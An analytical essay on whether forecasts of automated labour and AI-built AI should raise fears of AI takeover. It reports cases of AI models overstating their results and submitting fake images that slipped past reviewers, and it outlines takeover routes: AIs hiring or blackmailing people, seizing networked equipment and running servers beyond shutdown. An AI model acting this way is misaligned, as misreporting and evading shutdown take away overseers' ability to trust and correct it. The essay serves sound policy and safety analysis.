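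Amodei's reply shows that many AIs could go wrong at once, but not that they would want the same thing. Two power-hungry AIs might each want power for themselves. Copies of a single model are more likely to agree because their training was identical. But he also says that models display different personalities in different circumstances, which helps explain why tests might miss a dangerous one. If so, the hostile personality might appear in only some of the copies, and others might report the plot or help stop it.

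Karnofsky and Amodei both argue that AI could act through people and machines, in answer to the usual objection about resources, that it has no body. It could earn money, hire or blackmail people who never learn whom they are working for, and take over equipment already connected to the internet. Karnofsky also thought that the AIs could set up their own servers where people could not easily shut them down. Staying in operation afterwards would be harder, since the AIs would need power stations, chip factories and repair crews. They might have to leave people in charge of those for years, as the AIs in *AI 2027* do, and every extra year would give people another chance to discover the plan.

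### What the argument from numbers still assumes

If all five premises are true, AI that can do all computer work as well as people would need no further breakthrough before it could attempt a takeover. A date for labour-automating AI would then be close to the earliest date at which a takeover was possible. Getting from one date to the other still requires several assumptions:

- The forecast is for AI that can do *all* computer work, including hacking, persuasion and military planning. Half of entry-level office work is not enough.
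- Companies run it in the millions soon after building it, and give it access to the internet and to other copies.
- A large share of the copies have the same aim, the aim conflicts with people's interests, and safety tests do not reveal it.
- Nobody has a comparable number of loyal AIs to defend with.
- People do not discover the plan and shut the AIs down before they have money, servers and human helpers of their own.

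If Amodei's forecast is right, most of the first assumption would hold, because the powerful AI he describes is better than the most capable humans at remote work. Companies have commercial reasons to make the second assumption true, and they might do so within months. The last three assumptions do not follow from any forecast of automation, so evidence for or against them has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on AI behaviour or tests of how well monitoring works.

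### Waiting periods for AI that builds AI

By September 2026 Amodei was more worried about the automation of research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoes the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought the calls in 2023 to slow AI down had made little sense, because studying the weak models of that time to make later AI safe was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he thought researchers could learn a lot from the models of 2026, so an extra year or two would now be valuable.

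He also gave a new date for a more limited danger. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as the one in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The date and the danger again concern the same AI. But a botnet would not give AI lasting control over humanity's future, and he gave no date for anything worse.

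In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After a company trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

A large enough jump in general capability would trigger the waiting period, whether or not the model could do any particular job. The restriction would apply only to AI research, so the developer could not use the new model to design the next one until the wait was over. An accountancy firm could still use a model that could do all of its work, although Amodei's other principles include safety tests that might prevent this.

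The rule is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which an AI builds its successor, which builds another, without any human intervention or understanding. He wrote that AI could not yet do this but might be able to "in the near future". His proposal implies that the law could weaken the link between automated research and loss of control by giving people time to examine each generation of AI before it helps build the next.

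Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This calculation generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement to a model. A 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks.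 The six-week delay to training would gain only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. All of these estimates are uncertain.

Several critics thought that Amodei was asking for too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that people would lose control after six more generations of AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to only 84 days. Lifland wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so probably an agreement with China. He favoured pausing AI research as soon as possible.

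Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks it would be impossible to achieve and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. The complaint matters because two or three months would help much more if researchers already know roughly how to make AI safe than if they are missing something fundamental.

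### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many small custom models that businesses use could not.

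VandeHei and Allen mention no reply from Amodei to Sacks's charge. Before Sacks made it, Amodei had defended Anthropic's approach in a long post on X in August, and in September he had noted that the company's support for regulation got it accused of regulatory capture.

Parts of Amodei's proposal answer this objection. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so the small models that worry Sacks should be exempt. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the rules should not protect companies from being sued. A company trying to write rules in its own favour would normally want the opposite on both points. A drawback of the exemption is that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and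 modify, as VandeHei and Allen point out.

Other critics have questioned Anthropic's motives more broadly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was asking for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its waiting period and training delay. Investors evidently did not expect these measures to harm the company much.

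Amodei's financial interest is a good reason to check his forecasts against those of people who do not share it, but it does not make the forecasts wrong. Lifland and Häggström do not run AI companies, and both think he is asking for too little. Sacks raised a different kind of objection in September, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fears were "becoming a panic". The cost of complying with regulations is not evidence for that objection, which is about how dangerous AI is.

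## The 2026 letter from AI company employees

Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the danger of AI that builds AI, on 28 July 2026, with help from the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI progress, in case the world needs them. Amodei signed the letter four months before he proposed waiting periods for AI that builds AI. Unlike the 2023 letter, the seven-sentence *Pacing the Frontier* gives a reason to think that AI which may arrive soon could lead to AI that people cannot control.

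### From automated research to uncontrolled systems

After a sentence about AI's promise, the employees write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" (full text reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). This is a tentative forecast with no year. It reports what the companies believe, and "could be" allows for them to be wrong.

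"Automating" is also vague. Anthropic had disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But Anthropic also said that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, though this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", according to The Decoder. The employees presumably meant something closer to AI designing its own successor, since AI was already writing code.

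The next sentence connects the forecast to the warning. The employees admit that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress", but see a real risk that capabilities will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems."

The employees say AI that does research may be close, and people may lose control of the AI that this research produces. They openly move from one kind of AI to the other and explain why the first could lead to the second. Their explanation is Good's intelligence explosion, with no numbers for how likely the risk is or how long the acceleration would take. The AI 2027 forecasters, by contrast, give a range for each step.

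Engineers could also lose control of an AI system without the system taking over. They might be unable to explain why a new model behaves as it does, or to correct its faults, when the worst it does is perform its assigned tasks badly. The employees do not mention AI that has its own aims or the power to overcome opposition.

If the letter were only about research-automating AI, it would warn that companies may soon build such AI and that people may be unable to control it. The timing would be unchanged, but the employees' reason would no longer support the warning, because rapid acceleration is mainly a reason to worry about the systems that come later. If the letter were only about those later systems, it would warn that people might build AI they cannot control, but it would not indicate when.

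The employees write that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, so they want an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." A company that slowed down would need to know that its rivals had done the same. Experts quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would make this possible to verify.

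The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote that pacing might never be necessary, but that it "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis." Her argument requires only that automated research might arrive before governments could build the tools for pacing from scratch. If the tools would take four years to build, a forecast that automated research is five years away could justify starting now.

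### Who signed

The letter gathered 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

Mowshowitz quotes a count that compared the first day's signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Those who had not signed did not necessarily disagree, since the letter was less than a day old. The signatories also included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who know far better than most of their colleagues how close AI is to doing their research.

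OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, so the letter was not purely a message from employees to their bosses. The endorsements are good evidence that the companies took automated research seriously, but endorsing the letter was easy because it doesn't commit any company to slowing down.

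Asking for an option attracted people who would not have supported a ban. Dean Ball, who had argued against the Statement on Superintelligence before joining OpenAI, signed the letter. He wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing AI down might be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, also signed.

Seventy signatories left public comments, in which they described different timelines and dangers. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety tests at Meta, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and compared opposing it to playing chess against a far better player. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four." Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, thought automated research could make the pace of progress dangerous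 within a couple of years, though he did not think it was dangerous yet.

Others had different concerns. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment alongside safety. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the hacking skills of the best models, but feared that even moderately capable ones could attack poorly protected hospitals. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was not sure that automated research was the right focus for the government, although it is the subject of the letter's only request.

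### What counts as an emerging risk

The employees wrote that the world might need a way to gain time to improve security, oversee AI better and deal with "emerging risks". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence would cause human extinction, objected that "emerging risks" could refer to two very different things. He suspected the public would think of models that sometimes break out of their test environments and hack companies. He thought many signatories would mean future AIs that copy themselves, make themselves more intelligent and build automated factories until they crush humanity.

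Soares welcomed the letter as progress and called its sentence about automated research "Solid!" He mainly objected to the tone and the proposed remedies. He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing would not begin a joint statement by saying that its benefits were "not guaranteed". He also thought that security measures would be useless against AI that was rapidly improving itself, and that talking about them made the problem sound ordinary. He would have preferred the employees to say that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control.

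Mowshowitz replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and that this was the right choice because people who feared extinction and people who feared cyberattacks could both support preparing to slow down without first settling who was right. He thought Soares's version was more accurate and regretted that the employees hadn't used it, but believed the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. He disagreed with Soares about security measures, saying that they could be necessary without being sufficient, and that people could argue later about what else was needed.

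Soares was right about how some readers would understand the letter. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident a week before the letter was published. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey cited recent incidents of this kind as his reason for supporting the letter. He wanted mandatory rules for AI, especially in national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity. Such rules might prevent another breach without giving anyone a way to slow automated research.

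Still, the ambiguity of "emerging risks" weakens this letter less than the ambiguity of "human-competitive intelligence" weakened the 2023 letter. The 2023 argument depended on that phrase to connect evidence about existing systems to a warning about future ones. The employees use "emerging risks" only to describe what people might do with the extra time, after they have explained how automated research could lead to uncontrollable systems. Their request is clearly about the pace of automated AI development.

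The signatures show that more than 1,300 employees agreed that governments should develop tools for slowing AI down. They don't show that 1,300 experts were warning of a takeover, because that is only one meaning of a phrase in the letter, and employees could sign without deciding which meaning they intended.

A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter doubted that the letter would work, because the US government was unwilling to give international bodies a say over important military technology. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that officials know they lack expertise and that credible public statements help them justify acting. If so, a vague letter signed by a broad coalition may achieve more than a precise letter signed by a small one, at least as a first step.

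### Can AI do the research?

The connecting premise is true only if AI can do the research and this makes the research much faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from the research centre CSET, reports that some observers already see the beginnings of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools in a process that people still direct.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI could invent a new training method by itself. The target was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave AI agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing and used models that had not been exposed to the human paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.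 Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they had already been exposed to the human method.

This is fairly strong evidence that those models could not replace a good research team. But it concerns a single successful invention, which most human researchers might also fail to match with the same money. The result would be easier to interpret if Epoch had also given the problem to several people who did not know the answer.

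Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured a narrower skill, designing experiments and learning from the results. They created eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested proposed each experiment, and a separate AI, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the AI with the best human attempt.

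The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. If an expert needed the full 40 hours to reach a certain score, a model this efficient would reach it in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, because results varied greatly between tasks. The average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

Since December 2025, the efficiency of new models, meaning how quickly they reached a given result, had doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, had doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

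Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and most of the more efficient attempts combined known methods. This seems similar to the failure that Epoch found, but none of the human experts' submissions counted as inventions either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, or the tasks may not require invention.

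Real research is also messier than these tasks, which give quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the scores visible. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance. The test didn't cover choosing which problems to work on.

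The two studies suggest that AI is already very good at improving known methods but still poor at inventing new ones. How much AI would speed up research therefore depends on how much of the work is invention. Suppose AI does 80% of a company's research ten times faster, and people must do the other 20%, the inventing, at the usual speed. Work that used to take 100 days would take 28, making research about three and a half times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research could only go five times as fast, unless AI also learned to invent.

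When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast. The extrapolation assumes the skill grows as fast in a large company's research as it did in their small tasks.

### Is AI progress already accelerating?

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), let outsiders look at progress directly. It reports how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Researchers call the measure of the models' errors "loss", so a lower number is better.

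Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same material from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The figures show a speedup, but not that AI caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI could then have made several quick gains by using computing power it couldn't exploit before. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but argues that METR should have considered it. If gw is right, most of the jump was delayed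 human work, and the rate should fall once OpenAI has caught up.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since noted that two broad capability indices do not show the sudden break seen in OpenAI's loss figures.

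METR's study of Anthropic, which had persuaded Lifland and colleagues to move their dates closer, is a better test because the researchers tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they estimated progress had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. They found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration.

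A doubling matters partly because Anthropic had already chosen it as a warning sign. Under the company's safety policy, AI has "dramatically" accelerated progress once capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to reach this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) said she thought it already had. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

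That condition may not hold, because research could stay at twice its former speed for years, which would make later AI arrive sooner without causing an explosion. METR's study makes the first half of the employees' premise, that AI can speed up AI research, considerably more plausible than it was in July. The eventual size of the acceleration is still hard to predict, as the employees said.

### Faster research and the loss of control

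None of these studies tested whether an AI could deceive a government, survive a shutdown or win a conflict, or whether an AI doing research had aims of its own. Finding a better way to train a small model on one chip does not demonstrate any of these things. If automated research leads to a takeover, it will probably do so by producing later systems that have both such abilities and their own aims. The studies are evidence only about how soon those systems could arrive.

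The employees' claim about control also depends on how fast people get better at understanding and monitoring AI, which the studies did not measure. If AI made safety research five times faster too, people might keep up. One of the areas TasteVal covers, making models resist hostile prompts, is a kind of safety research. Zachary Kenton, who leads a Google team working on human oversight of AI, wrote beside his signature that oversight was solvable but researchers needed more time.

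There are reasons to expect safety research to lag. Xerxes Dotiwalla, also of Google, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so "when it matters." AI is best at research that gives quick, clear scores, and there is no such score for whether a model would remain loyal if it had the chance to seize power. Lorica plans to watch how much of the work of developing new models AI does in 2027, and whether people are getting better at monitoring them. Both are more closely related to the employees' worry than forecasts of when AI will be able to do office work.

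Two signatories have since started to discuss what a tool for pacing might look like. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, agreed that people must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, but warned that pretraining loss does not measure anything a model learns later. A limit based only on that loss would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as almost the same model. It would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

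## How far an early date for automation makes takeover more urgent

Suppose the evidence of faster AI research persuades someone that AI will probably be able to do most paid work within five years. How much more this person should worry about takeover depends on how likely AI capable of takeover would be if the forecast came true, compared with if it failed, and automation forecasts do not estimate either probability.

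### A calculation with invented numbers

Let *a* be the chance that labour-automating AI arrives within five years. If it does, let *p* be the chance that a superhuman strategic actor exists within ten years. If it doesn't, let *r* be that chance. The total chance of a superhuman strategic actor within ten years is then *ap* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Rearranging this gives *r* + *a*(*p* − *r*). Raising *a* by 30 percentage points raises the total by 30 points multiplied by *p* − *r*, so how much urgency an automation forecast adds depends on that difference. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

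| *p* | *r* | Total if *a* is 50% | Total if *a* is 80% | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 74% | 24 points |
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 18% | 3 points |
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 48% | 3 points |

Someone who holds the views in the top row should find an early date for automation very alarming, because it makes a strategic actor much more likely. For someone with the views in the middle row, it should make little difference. The bottom row shows that a small difference between *p* and *r* is not necessarily reassuring. Someone with those views has good reason to be frightened, but the automation forecast adds very little to that fear.

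Much of the disagreement about *p* is about takeoff. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers, and asks how fast physical technology would then advance. On the "fast" view, AI improves itself until it is unfathomably superhuman within months, and soon afterwards develops technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the "slow" view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all and think research would speed up modestly at most.

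The fast and slow views both fit well within the ten-year window, so either could support a high *p*. On the sceptical view, *p* is barely larger than *r*. Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about existential risk now expect AGI very early but expect AI to transform the real world very late. The two beliefs are consistent, and telling these people that AGI is near will not change their minds.

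Even with a fast takeoff, however, *p* could be low if companies had learned how to give AI the aims they intended.

There are also two reasons why *p* might be larger than *r*. Automating labour could help to cause a takeover, for example by earning AI companies the money to build much larger models. Or early automation could just be a sign that AI is progressing quickly, with the same progress leading separately to a strategic actor. The distinction matters to a government, even though a forecaster can ignore it, because if automation is only a sign, a law that kept AI out of offices would reduce *a* without making takeover much less likely.

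### If AI research comes first

AI companies might automate their own research before anyone automates most other work. Much of the research happens on computers, the companies understand it better than nursing or law, and they do not need to sell the result to customers. Lifland and colleagues expected this order in November 2026, although many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected computing and mathematics to be among the last fields automated.

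If research is automated first, a forecast date for automating labour could be too late to serve as a warning. Sarma and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI advances rapidly inside laboratories while the economy changes slowly. Some experts find this especially worrying because outsiders would see little of the progress until companies decided to release the results. A strategic actor could then exist while most lawyers, nurses and plumbers were still working.

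That future falls under *r*, the chance of a strategic actor without early labour automation. The bottom row of the table could describe someone who takes this possibility seriously. If they learned that labour automation was probably far off and lowered *a* from 50% to 20%, the total would fall only from 45% to 42%. Learning that automation will come early or late should therefore change this person's level of worry only slightly.

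An automation date can also be too early, if bottlenecks then delay far more capable AI. Since the error can go in either direction, adding or subtracting a few years won't correct it. Watching AI research directly would be better. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their assumptions about long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Neither test involves counting jobs, but the best evidence, such as records of who or what wrote the code, belongs to AI companies, whose researchers have an incentive to emphasise how much AI contributes.

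If AIs took control but needed people until robots could replace them, as in *AI 2027*, a forecast for robots might still indicate how long people would survive after losing control, though not when they would lose it.

### What freelance work reveals

The Remote Labor Index is one of the most direct measures of how much paid work AI can do. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects on the online marketplace Upwork, according to 凤凰网. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

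When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models caused only part of the rise. In the July test, a second AI agent played a demanding client, checked each file against the brief and sent faulty work back. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, while the other new models could spend $50. Employers can use the same methods, so the rise is still a real gain in what AI can do for them.

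The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, which is a good reason to raise *a*. But freelance projects come with a written brief and the necessary files, and many jobs do not. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. This work requires models to gather context for themselves. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried newer models on Epoch's work, and none of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

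The index is much weaker evidence of strategic ability, because its projects have no opponent. Clients want the work to succeed and provide what is needed, whereas a government trying to shut an AI down would hide its plans and change them when they failed. Mistakes also matter more in a conflict, since a freelancer can disappoint more than half of all clients and still make a living, but an AI caught in the early stages of a takeover might not get another chance. If a plan had five steps, and the AI succeeded at each one as often as Fable 5.2 completes freelance projects, the plan would work about once in 80 attempts, though an AI that could retry failed steps in secret would do better.

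A high score is still slightly relevant to takeover, because an AI that can finish paid projects without help can earn money, as the AIs in Bengio's and Karnofsky's scenarios do. Two of the less prominent findings from July are more relevant. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human reviewers with AI, the AI reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of nearly three. GPT-5.5 also submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model itself. If companies rely on AI to check the work of other AIs, a dishonest system may get past the checks. These findings are some evidence about *p*, although deceiving a client about a picture is much easier than hiding a plot from a state.

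The July results are also a reason for caution about using programming to forecast the automation of all labour. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, and the AI 2027 forecasters relied on this pattern for some of their dates. The pattern did not hold for the projects in the index.

### The charge that AGI is a distraction

Some critics object to basing policy on AGI forecasts at all. In *The AGI Mythology* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed worries about data centres' harm to the climate because he thought people would not cooperate to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, building AGI is the best hope.

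AI Now's strongest point is that companies define and date AGI too vaguely for anyone to dispute their claims. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly treats AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. A forecast of AGI in that sense predicts profits and gives no indication of when AI might be able to defeat a government.

AI Now also argues that warnings of existential risk help the industry, because they make flawed products seem all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. That may be true, but an accurate warning could have the same effects. The institute's evidence that AGI is not close also predates AI's rapid improvement at freelance work. It cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They may still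 be right that scale alone is not enough.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that even "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. The label covers systems that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess and translate text, and it encourages people to imagine one machine that does everything. Bender is right that progress in one of these systems may not be evidence of progress in another. Her objection is weaker for today's general-purpose models, since one of them, Claude Fable 5, attempted freelance projects ranging from architecture to audio.

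The forum post *AGI Hype* explains how a vague definition of AGI could benefit companies. It notes that OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to outperform people, while a later definition requires only performance "comparable to humans across a broad spectrum of tasks". An AI that can replace a remote worker could meet the later definition, yet companies talk about AGI as an unstoppable force that even its creators cannot control.

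The author then says that if lawmakers concentrate on AGI and it never arrives, companies would make money from ordinary AI with few rules. If lawmakers concentrated on ordinary AI instead, the rules would limit the companies' power. The author thinks the effect on companies is unclear if AGI does arrive, so companies have little to lose by steering attention towards it.

This assumes that a law can't deal with both AGI and ordinary AI. The independent audits and whistleblower protections that Toner recommended to senators would help with both. One commenter asked whether the author's preferred policies would be bad if AGI were near, and suggested that tackling present harms might also help prevent later ones. The author replied that governments should weigh evidence from the whole field instead of relying on Altman's word, and then divide their effort among short-, medium- and long-term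 risks, a position that someone who fears takeover could accept.

Cotra, who takes the danger seriously, makes a more damaging criticism of early dates. She says that people who expect AGI within one or two years are more likely than others to mean a weaker kind of AI. That definition raises *a*, because weaker AI is easier to build, but lowers *p*, because weaker AI is further from being able to overpower anyone.

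Suppose a forecaster gives mild AGI an 80% chance of arriving within five years and strong AGI a 30% chance. The forecaster puts the chance that a strategic actor follows within the ten years at 40% after mild AGI and 90% after strong AGI, and sets *r* at 10% in each case. Both definitions give a total of 34%, as they should, since the choice of definition doesn't change the danger. But if the forecaster equivocates as the five-year argument does, combining the 80% for mild AGI with the 90% for strong AGI, the total rises to 74%.

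Sarma and colleagues report that in 2024 war games, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Preparation takes years

One reply to the critics is that society needs so long to prepare that even a distant date calls for action now. Toner (2025) observed in her newsletter *Rising Tide* that "long" timelines to advanced AI had become remarkably short. The philosopher Toby Ord summarises her argument in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in perhaps 10 to 20 years and wanted to start preparing because the work could take that long. Their opponents saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years. By 2025, many people with "long" timelines were predicting human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose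 median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

Toner's observation is a good answer to anyone who uses a sceptic's forecast as a reason to do nothing. But her dates are for human-level AI and Erdil's is for the automation of remote work, so neither indicates how long people have before a strategic actor could exist.

The argument from preparation time does not need an early date for automation. Suppose adequate safeguards would take ten years to build. In the middle row of the table, a strategic actor has a 15% chance of arriving before the safeguards are ready, even without a new automation forecast. That would be ample reason to start building them. A more alarming forecast raises the chance to 18%, which adds very little to the case. People who argue from preparation time should therefore focus on defending a figure like the 15% by giving reasons for their views of *p*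 and *r*.

The expected date also affects which preparations make sense. Ord points out that a measure designed for AI arriving in 2028 could backfire if it arrives in 2035. American export controls may deprive Chinese companies of advanced chips for a few years, but by 2035 China would have had 13 years to develop its own chip industry. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that would be useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination.

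### Dangers that arrive before AGI

Another reply is that AI does not have to be AGI to be dangerous. Sarma and colleagues write that systems short of general intelligence could pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biology and persuasion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety policies that require stricter precautions when a model acquires particular dangerous abilities, whether or not it counts as AGI.

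Some dangers from AI don't depend on AGI, so critics can't dismiss concern about AI just by doubting that AGI will arrive. But most of these dangers, such as terrorists using a model to make a virus, don't involve AI takeover. An urgent warning of takeover would still need separate evidence about AI's abilities and aims.

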